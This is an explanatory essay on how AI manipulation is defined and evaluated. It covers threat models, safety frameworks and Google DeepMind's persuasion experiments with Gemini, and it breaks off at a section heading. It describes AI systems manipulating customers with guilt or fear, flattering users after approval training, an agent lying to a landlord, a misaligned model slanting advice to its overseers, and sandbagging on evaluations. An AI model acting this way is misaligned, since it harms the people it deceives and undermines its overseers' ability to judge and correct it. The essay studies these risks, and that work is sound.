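# Evaluating whether AI models can manipulate people: threat models, evidence and the scope of voluntary frameworks

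## What counts as manipulation and what an evaluation can measure

A manipulation evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can change what people believe or do by illegitimate means. Most of the models tested are large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as Google's Gemini. Some developers run these tests around the release of a new model and publish a summary of the results. Academic groups also run them. The European Union addresses manipulation in its AI Act and in a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models.

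El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that chatbots change the risk of manipulation, even though salespeople, politicians and parents manipulated others long before chatbots existed. A chatbot can adapt to each message, and over a long conversation it can shift the user's view in steps too small to notice. Chatbots also hold far too many conversations for people to review.

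Some tests are designed around a person who deliberately uses a model to manipulate others. But a model may also manipulate people when nobody has asked it to, and these tests might not catch that. Whether they do depends on the definition of manipulation and on what the tests measure.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication, legitimate or not. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as manipulation that instils a false belief. They exclude coercion from persuasion because a person could, at least in theory, resist persuasion, while coercion works through incentives too strong to refuse, such as a threat of violence.

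Suppose a bank's chatbot is advising a retired customer with $50,000 in savings, and the bank wants her to move the money into one of its investment funds. If the chatbot sets out the fund's fees, its good and bad years, and the reasons why money she won't need for a decade might earn more there, it is using rational persuasion, even though the bank profits if she agrees. If it writes that a grandmother who cared about her family would not let their inheritance wither away, it is manipulating her, although the message contains no false statement about the fund. If it writes that the fund has never had a losing year when it has had three, it is deceiving her. If it controls her account and threatens to freeze it until she signs, it is coercing her.

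Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body, and they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. They also list threats among the manipulative strategies a chatbot can use, so a threat that a user could easily ignore would count as manipulation rather than coercion.

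Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each family has trouble with cases that another handles well. An influential version of the bypassing view defines manipulation as hidden influence, but a guilt trip and a teenager's nagging for a new phone are not hidden. Trickery accounts cover the guilt trip, because it tricks someone into feeling unwarranted guilt, but have trouble with the nagging. Some philosophers have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. Others, including Anne Barnhill, think that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence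 that seems objectionable and asking whether it is a problem.

Evaluators have mostly taken the practical approach of drawing up lists. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted eight "manipulative cues" in a model's replies, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They chose the cues from a longer catalogue by El-Sayed and colleagues, with advice from outside experts. A list makes counting possible, but the count misses anything not on the list. Flattery and cherry-picking are in the longer catalogue but not among the eight, so a chatbot that flattered the bank's customer and showed her only the fund's good years could score zero.

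### Process, outcome and the problem of intent

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or decision-making. Outcome harm is any bad result of the changed belief or action. If the customer ignores the remark about her family, she has suffered only process harm. If she moves her money after a fair and accurate explanation and the market then collapses, her loss is purely an outcome harm.

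They recommend more attention to process, partly because outcomes depend so heavily on the person. The same encouragement to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, which makes them hard to trace back to a chatbot. They also argue that manipulation tends to produce bad outcomes anyway, because people make worse choices when something has interfered with their judgement. That last claim is empirical, and an evaluation can test it.

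Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is always wrong. Many writers hold that it is, at least to some degree, even when a greater good outweighs the wrong. Shlomo Cohen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, replies that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to put each other at ease and smooth over awkwardness. If the word is used as broadly as he uses it, an evaluation that treats every manipulative act as a harm would count acts that are not wrong. The objection has less force against the cues that evaluators actually count, since gaslighting and fearmongering do not put people at ease.

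Micah Carroll and colleagues set out a different account in 2023, with four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, the score used to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. A chatbot whose reward rises with each sale has such an incentive. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) took up this work in their proposals for European law, *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. The short definition they quote leaves out harm, which is a separate question. Under that definition, a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly.

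The words "as if" are there because manipulation ordinarily implies intent, and it is unclear what would settle whether a language model intends to manipulate. Researchers have no agreed way to identify a model's aims from its internal computations, and its statements about its own motives are just more generated text. The people around the model also have intentions, which may differ. The bank may want sales but not guilt trips, and the developer may have had neither in mind.

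Franklin and colleagues therefore favour a purely behavioural notion of intent. On one version, a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will lead there, and gains from the outcome. This is easier to test, though still difficult, because a prediction inside a model is nearly as hard to observe as an intention. The criterion is useful because it separates a systematic pattern from an accident, and a tester can look for patterns. One way would be to reverse the goal. If the chatbot makes customers feel guilty about saving when its task is to sell the fund, and guilty about investing when its task is to keep them in savings accounts, its use of guilt depends on the goal. If it makes the same remarks whatever the goal, they look more like a habit of style.

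Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that covertness is also an imperfect test, because people can know that someone is exploiting their guilt and still give in.

El-Sayed and colleagues avoid both difficulties by defining manipulative *outputs* without reference to intent or covertness. Under their working definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. Two years later, Akbulut and colleagues reintroduced "deliberately" in their verbal definition, but their measurements do not depend on it. They count cues in the text and record what people believe and do afterwards.

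### Capability, propensity and efficacy

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it. Some definitions also refer to the model itself trying. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. Under either definition, a poor result is weak evidence of inability, because the tester may have written bad instructions or the model may have refused. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out a model's full ability or tendencies.

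Propensity is how often a model manipulates in a given setting, whether or not it succeeds. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two interact, so a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate may do badly on a persuasion task, and we would learn little about its skill from the failure.

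Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also show why abilities and tendencies need different mathematics. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success on a task as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. A tendency, however, can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves, making success proportional to σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)). Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because it is worth $15 on average, but an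 overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

Manipulation tests still usually report a plain rate, such as the share of replies that contain a cue. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that such rates depend on the mix of situations in the test and can fail to separate tendency from ability. So a propensity figure applies only to the setting in which it was measured, and different instructions or topics may give a different figure.

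Efficacy is how much a model's influence changes people's beliefs or behaviour, measured against a comparison group. The comparison matters because some people would have changed their minds anyway. For example, a hypothetical evaluation could compare customers advised about a bank's fund by one of two chatbots with a group that reads a leaflet.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
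| Replies containing a manipulative cue (propensity) | 40% | 10% |
| Customers who move their money after the chat | 25 in 100 | 32 in 100 |
| Customers who move their money after the leaflet | 20 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Extra customers moved by the chatbot (efficacy) | 5 in 100 | 12 in 100 |

Model A uses four times as many manipulative cues as Model B, so someone worried about process harm would worry more about A. But across a million customers, B would shift 120,000 people and A 50,000, which matters a good deal if the fund is a bad one.

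B's extra 12 customers don't show that it is the better manipulator, because they may have responded to good arguments. Efficacy counts a change of mind whatever caused it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". Checking whether customers who met more cues were more likely to change their minds wouldn't settle the question either. A model might use the most cues on people who resist, which would make the cues look less effective than they are. This example is hypothetical, but in experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success.

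The table does not include a figure for capability. To estimate it, a tester would tell both models to use any means available, then refine those instructions until the results stopped improving. If B then moved 30 customers in 100 and A still moved 5, B would be far more capable, and most of that capability would not have shown in its ordinary behaviour.

### Misuse, emergent manipulation and the case between

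Misuse is manipulation that a user, a deployer or an attacker deliberately obtains from a model. A deployer is a company, such as the bank, that builds a product on the model. The bank would be misusing the model if it gave the chatbot standing instructions to make customers feel guilty. Emergent manipulation arises from training or from the pursuit of a goal, without any user, deployer or developer asking for it. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) described it in models that researchers had trained to earn a thumbs-up from users.

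Many cases of practical interest fall between the two. The bank might tell its chatbot to get customers into the fund without saying how, and the chatbot might use guilt trips without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues call this "non-explicit steering". They gave their model a covert goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation, but did not direct it to use manipulative cues. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an earlier experiment of the same type, by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful choices without instructions about tactics.

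How to classify this case depends on the definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, a bank that conceals its sales goal has already ordered manipulation, and the case is misuse. For El-Sayed and colleagues, a hidden goal is not enough for manipulation; the chatbot must exploit a bias or misrepresent something. If the bank never asked for that, the manipulation is emergent, even though the bank supplied the goal that led to it. Akbulut and colleagues describe the condition as a view of the model's "more intrinsic propensity", which seems a little strong for a model told to argue one side. The condition cannot show what the same model would do without that instruction. King (2026), announcing the same research for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful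 manipulation*, described it as a simulation of misuse.

If thorough elicitation shows that a model cannot manipulate people when told to, it probably won't do so unprompted, so the distinction between instructed and unprompted manipulation arguably matters little for testing. The distinction does matter once a model turns out to be capable, because the two cases need different responses. Banning malicious users is a reasonable answer to misuse, but it doesn't protect an ordinary customer whose chatbot learned in training to manipulate people.

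Developers do much of their testing under a safety framework, a published company policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the organisation that introduced the idea, reports that companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025. The stated purpose is to keep the risks of advanced models at an acceptable level by committing the company in advance to stronger security, safeguards on use or, in some cases, a halt. California's Senate Bill 53 now also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Most of the policies define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, and Google calls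 its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model like A, which manipulates often but not very well, could easily stay below such a threshold.

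## Threat models of AI manipulation

Whether a model like A is a concern depends on how its manipulation would lead to harm. A threat model describes who causes the harm, who suffers it, the steps that lead to it and the model abilities those steps require. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

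Developers derive their tests from threat models. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Developers therefore don't design tests for paths that nobody has thought of.

| Threat model | Actor | Target | Channel | What the model needs |
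|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and fraud | A user | Strangers | Messages, posts, calls | Skill at persuasion; compliance with harmful requests |
| Manipulative products | A deployer | Its own customers | The product's chat window | Skill at steering people unnoticed; compliance with hidden instructions |
| Training for approval or engagement | Nobody intends the harm | The model's user | Everyday conversation | A tendency to flatter or to encourage dependence; little skill |
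| Agents and third parties | A model working on a user's task | Someone outside the conversation | Emails, negotiations, purchases | A tendency to cheat when honest means fail; access to tools |
| Misaligned models | The model itself | Staff or officials who rely on it | Advice and analysis | An objective of its own; influence over well-informed people; concealment |
| Accumulation | Many actors, often without intent | A whole population | All of the above | A slight lean in one direction; very wide use |

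### Propaganda and fraud

A fraudster has to find targets, write to them, keep the conversation going and get them to send money or reveal a password. A propagandist does much the same to win a vote or keep someone at home on election day. Each conversation used to take up a person's time, which limited how many people they could target. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that persuasive models help remove this limit. In their experiments, AI models changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

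The threat depends on how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do. Concern should be higher if the model complies with malicious requests and outperforms the people an attacker could hire for the same money, and lower if it reliably refuses, even when users try to trick it. But refusals offer little protection if anyone can download the model, because attackers can then remove its safeguards. Attackers also have to reach their targets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

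Results may not carry over even from propaganda to fraud. In two studies, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Telling the model to give information about an issue made it relatively better at changing opinions, but not at getting people to act. A test that measures opinions may therefore be a poor guide to fraud, which succeeds only if the victim acts. Some election threats also involve little conversation. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) lists forged election records alongside personalised advertisements and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. A chat experiment would not measure how convincing a forged record looks.

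### Products that manipulate their own customers

The bank in the earlier example can write its sales goal into the chatbot's hidden instructions. When a conversation is suitable, the chatbot steers it towards the fund, and the customer moves her money believing she has had neutral advice.

A company that runs a popular chatbot could manipulate all its users at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

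*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler form of persuasion. The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots received a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Among other participants, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effects were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

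The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the subject, which partly explains the result. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen an issue that touches on jobs and money and had added features to encourage conversations about them. But participants who gave the chatbot more chances were no more persuaded, so brief asides may be weak persuasion. Testing only the overt conversation would have led to a large overestimate of what covert steering could do.

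The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which suggests that manipulation has a commercial cost. This is somewhat reassuring about political steering by a provider, but less so about the bank, whose customers raise the subject of money themselves. Evaluators should therefore test the product in its real setting and check whether customers notice the manipulation. The results are more worrying if the model follows the hidden instruction, customers change their decisions and few suspect anything, and less worrying if the model refuses or tells customers about the sales goal.

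### Training for approval or engagement

A developer may train a model to earn high ratings from users or to keep them talking. This training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can include flattery and agreement with mistaken beliefs. The user enjoys the conversations, comes back more often and relies more on what the chatbot writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites multiple studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous actions. Carroll's experiments with training on thumbs-up ratings produced manipulation of this kind in the laboratory.

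A model that is bad at persuading sceptical strangers could still be dangerous to a lonely user who already half-believes something, because that user may need only encouragement. Testing whether the model refuses malicious requests doesn't help detect this danger, because nobody has made such a request.

A relevant test would give the model no instruction to persuade, run for many conversations and include users who are easy to influence. It would also compare the model before and after training on user feedback. An increase in flattery after training would be a reason for concern, especially if it occurred mostly with vulnerable users. A low and stable rate of flattery across long conversations would be reassuring. Five minutes of chat would not be enough, since people who use these systems for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find them persuasive.

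### Agents that deal with third parties

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or making purchases, with limited supervision. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to negotiate a lower rent, and the landlord refuses. The agent then invents a rival offer that expires at midnight, and the landlord gives in. The tenant learns only that the rent is lower. The agent lied to achieve the tenant's goal, though nobody had asked it to lie.

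Agents can also research a person before contacting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that agents could send presents to a target or blackmail them. The report also includes an estimate that complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written by people. Many of those complaints were presumably honest, but the estimate indicates that models can already affect people who never chose to talk to one.

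The obvious way to test whether an agent will deceive third parties on its user's behalf is to give it a task it cannot complete honestly. Concern should fall if the agent reports failure and rise if it starts to deceive as the task gets harder, particularly if it has been told to be honest. Experiments on how a model treats its own user cannot replace this test, because an agent negotiating for a tenant might be honest with the tenant but deceive the landlord. The landlord also cannot rate the agent, so if a developer trained it on the tenant's satisfaction, the training might even reward successful lies to landlords.

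### A misaligned model and the people who oversee it

A misaligned model pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the worry that such a model might talk people into doing things for it before it is able to operate independently.

Executives, regulators and safety staff may rely on a model's analysis when they decide how much freedom to give it. If the model slants that analysis, they may relax a restriction or approve a release too early, which gives the model more freedom to pursue its objective. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that discredits safety objections when advising executives while appearing compliant to safety engineers. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned system could sway its own auditors.

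Here the targets are a few well-informed people who can consult colleagues and check the data. The average effect on thousands of survey participants is weak evidence of how these people would respond. Testers could instead give a model the same facts each time and check whether its advice changes with the reader's authority or with how the decision would affect the model. There is more reason for concern if the advice consistently favours the model, and less if it stays the same.

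A low score on a persuasion test is also less reassuring in this case than in the others, because a misaligned model might deliberately perform below its ability (known as sandbagging). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* asks companies to minimise this risk when they evaluate their models.

### Small influences across a population

Akbulut and colleagues point out that a small harm to each person may add up to large-scale harm to a society. This could happen without a propagandist or a misaligned model if millions of people asked chatbots for advice and the answers all leaned slightly one way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a broader version, in which the combined effect of many products undermines shared knowledge, even though no single product does. In this scenario, people find it so hard to tell truth from falsehood that they stop trying, and they come to treat AI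 systems as authorities in place of human experts.

If chatbots influenced opinion in different directions, their effects on average opinion would partly cancel out. The danger is greater when they lean the same way, which is plausible because a few companies control the most widely used chatbots. A developer that tests one model at a time could find a negligible lean and miss that its competitors' models share it. Detecting this would require comparing models and collecting data on how often people raise the topic.

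Those data are fairly reassuring about elections at present. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting. There would be more reason for concern if that share grew and the leading models leaned the same way politically.

### Reach, efficacy and persistence

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines harmful manipulation in terms of two quite different targets, "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A simple product makes it easier to compare them:

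lasting changes = reach × efficacy × persistence

Reach is the number of people the influence could affect. Efficacy, as before, is the extra share of them who change their minds. Persistence is the share of that change that remains when the decision is due. In the example below, a chatbot with ten million users favours one candidate several months before an election, and another model advises a single official who must sign an approval the next day.

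| Invented figures | Chatbot with a mass audience | Adviser to one official |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 1 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| Persistence | 15% | 90% |
| Lasting changes | 15,000 votes | 0.27 decisions |

If 15,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 30,000 votes, which would overturn a result decided by 20,000 votes but not one decided by 200,000. The official's case has no such threshold. The decision has a 27% chance of going the other way, and the harm if it does depends entirely on what the official controls. The official's case may therefore be the more serious risk, even though its product is smaller.

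The mass-audience figures are invented but plausible. An efficacy of 1 in 100 matches Velez and colleagues' estimate for covert steering on their yes-or-no question, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. On persistence, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained after one month. The official's figures have no comparable basis because these experiments recruited members of the public.

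The number of people an AI reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is with each of them. An openly persuasive conversation moved 21 people in 100, but if only one user in twenty were willing to have one, such conversations would move about 1 in 100 of all users.

The product also does not show who is affected. If a companion app with ten million users persuaded one in 10,000 to stop taking an essential medicine and did the others no harm, 1,000 people would stop taking it, but an experiment with 3,000 participants would probably include no cases.

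### Whether manipulation can be catastrophic

Manipulation usually works more slowly than a biological attack, which can kill many people within days, and people who have been manipulated can change their minds again. In its framework, Google recommends the same security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that gives serious help with biological or cyber attacks, but it argues that the slower pace of harm and the possibility of social defences count against costlier measures. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's main framework for severe risks, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation.

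Evidence from outside the laboratory gives this side some support. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the advantage over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, suggests that influencing people may be harder in the real world than in a study. People outside a study hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong. Still, a successful covert campaign would be hard to observe, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence about covert manipulation than about open persuasion.

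The main objection to leaving persuasion out of a framework is that its harms may not be reversible. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a framework can reasonably leave out harms that society can repair after they begin. But he argues that persuasion may not be one of them, because the people it has persuaded might not want to repair anything. The same could apply to institutions if a model's advice shaped what regulators, journalists and voters believed about AI, since they are the people who are supposed to notice the problem.

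Slow harm can also become irreversible. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms that eventually passes a critical threshold. On the accumulative view, manipulation could contribute to catastrophe by leaving a society less able to cope with a later shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's related point from 2002 that even a very slow decline may matter for policy now, because near-term choices could determine whether it becomes inevitable.

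Linch, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), adds two routes to catastrophe. Superhuman manipulation could be key to many of the earliest ways AI systems might take control from humans. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs at a critical time or entrench preferences that people would have rejected after better reflection. Linch accepts that current models' persuasive ability is within the human range, so this is a forecast about future models.

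For present models, the evidence favours the gradual view of mass persuasion, because effects fade and covert effects are small. No measured effect comes close to OpenAI's former "Critical" threshold, the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. But fading matters much less when the target is one official, because the influence has to last only until the official signs off on a decision, though whether that decision can be reversed depends on what it authorises.

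Successful defences could also cause harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people might respond to AI persuasion by becoming stubborn and then fail to take important new ideas seriously. Someone who has learned to dismiss every argument from a chatbot will also dismiss a sound warning, and an efficacy test would record this dismissal as no effect.

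## Experiments in which people talk to a model told to persuade them

Researchers can measure efficacy directly only on people. In the usual design, they ask participants for an opinion, randomly assign some of them to chat with a model instructed to argue one side, and then ask everyone again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference between them afterwards can be attributed to the conversation.

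Most of these trials measure persuasion without determining whether any of it was manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues adapted the design to study manipulation. Google, which has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, tests its models with methods based on theirs.

### How Google DeepMind set up its experiments

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working sites, where people do short online tasks for money. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United States (3,749 participants), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762). The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

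Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between two fictional funds, one steady and one riskier. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning and a slower one with few side effects.

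They then split the participants at random into three groups of roughly equal size. One group had no contact with AI and turned over cards with short arguments. The other two chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as moving the participant towards the riskier fund. Gemini had instructions to pursue this goal with specific manipulative cues in the "explicit steering" group, but not in the "non-explicit steering" group.

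The cards were one-sided too. A participant whose cards favoured the riskier fund saw three arguments for it and three against the steady one. The comparison therefore shows how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does. The effect would probably be larger if the conversation were compared with no persuasion.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again, and the researchers counted two kinds of change. To be counted, participants who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards had to cross the midpoint of the scale. Those who started on the same side, or exactly in the middle, had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80.

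Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and give away part of a bonus of about $3. In finance they could ask to see an adviser and invest an extra $1, and in health they could ask to see an adviser and spend their bonus on a trial of the supplement. None of these offers was real. The researchers explained the deception at the end with a video and a compulsory quiz.

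### Results by subject and country

The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The last column gives the odds ratio for each kind of steering, with non-explicit steering first.

| Participants who | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratios against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
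| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 and 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 and 4.76 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 and 1.20 |
| Finance: invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 and 1.52 |
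| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 and 1.07 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

An odds ratio compares two groups by the number of people in each who changed sides for every person who did not. In finance, 327 people under explicit steering changed sides and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Among the card readers, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 4.51. The share of people who changed sides was 65% under explicit steering and 35% among the card readers, so the share was less than twice as high although the odds were 3.44 times as high.

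By this measure the model did best in finance and worst in health, where people who talked to it under non-explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. But much of this ranking is due to differences between the cards. Under explicit steering, more people strengthened their view in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratio is far lower in health because 58% of people who read the health cards strengthened their view, compared with only 17% of those who read the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues note that they presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them more appealing. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects.

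The finance result may not be evidence of successful manipulation either. The researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some participants changed their minds because they understood the funds better.

Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on belief. Only two of the six actions, signing a petition and investing the bonus, showed a statistically significant increase. Investing the bonus is an indirect sign of the model's influence, because participants invested in whatever mix of funds they had finally chosen. Someone who rejected Gemini's advice and then invested the bonus in their own choice would also have counted.

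Results differed by country, mainly between India and the other two. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, as did five of the 12 between the UK and the US. Indian participants were more likely to take the offered actions in policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen a belief and to donate.

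Akbulut and colleagues made these comparisons with all three groups combined, including the card readers, and gave no separate odds ratios for each country. The results therefore show that people in the three countries change their minds and accept offers at different rates, but not that Gemini had more influence in one country than in another.

### The instructions in the non-explicit condition

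The instructions that Gemini received under non-explicit steering determine whether the study provides any evidence about emergent manipulation. They gave Gemini a hidden goal and, as mentioned earlier, banned deception and invented misinformation. That ban does not obviously rule out using guilt or fear.

In the policy conversations, a model judge found at least one of the eight cues in 8.8% of Gemini's replies under these instructions, compared with 30.3% under explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and blaming outsiders. So Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics without being asked to, but it was pursuing a goal the researchers had given it.

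The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which a language model played the participant. These included a condition with no hidden goal, in which Gemini was told only to help the simulated participant reach a decision. In that condition, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue, compared with 22.3% with a hidden goal and 64.5% with explicit steering. Rates were higher in simulation than with people, so only the comparison between conditions is useful. It suggests that most of the cues that appear without explicit steering come from giving the model a side to argue.

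In every conversation with a human participant, the model had a side to argue for. The experiments therefore test the case between misuse and emergent manipulation, and can't show whether Gemini would manipulate people in ordinary use.

### More cues but little more effect

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of policy replies that contained a cue. But the share of participants who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, and the share who agreed to sign a petition rose only from 39% to 40%. Neither increase was statistically significant. The finding that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict success is partly based on these results.

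Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether individual cues correlated with success. Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed outsiders or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

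The evidence against a link between cues and success is weaker than it may seem. With about 500 people in each group, the policy experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more in the share who changed sides. Before rounding, explicit steering did better than non-explicit steering on all 12 measures in the table, significantly so on three. These results are not independent, because the same people supplied several of the measures, but they still look more like a small benefit from manipulation than none.

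The largest difference was in health, where 55% changed sides under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering. The researchers had checked the model judge and counted cues only in policy conversations, so it is not known whether Gemini's use of cues explains the gap. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than the cues, because only one included the ban on deception.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

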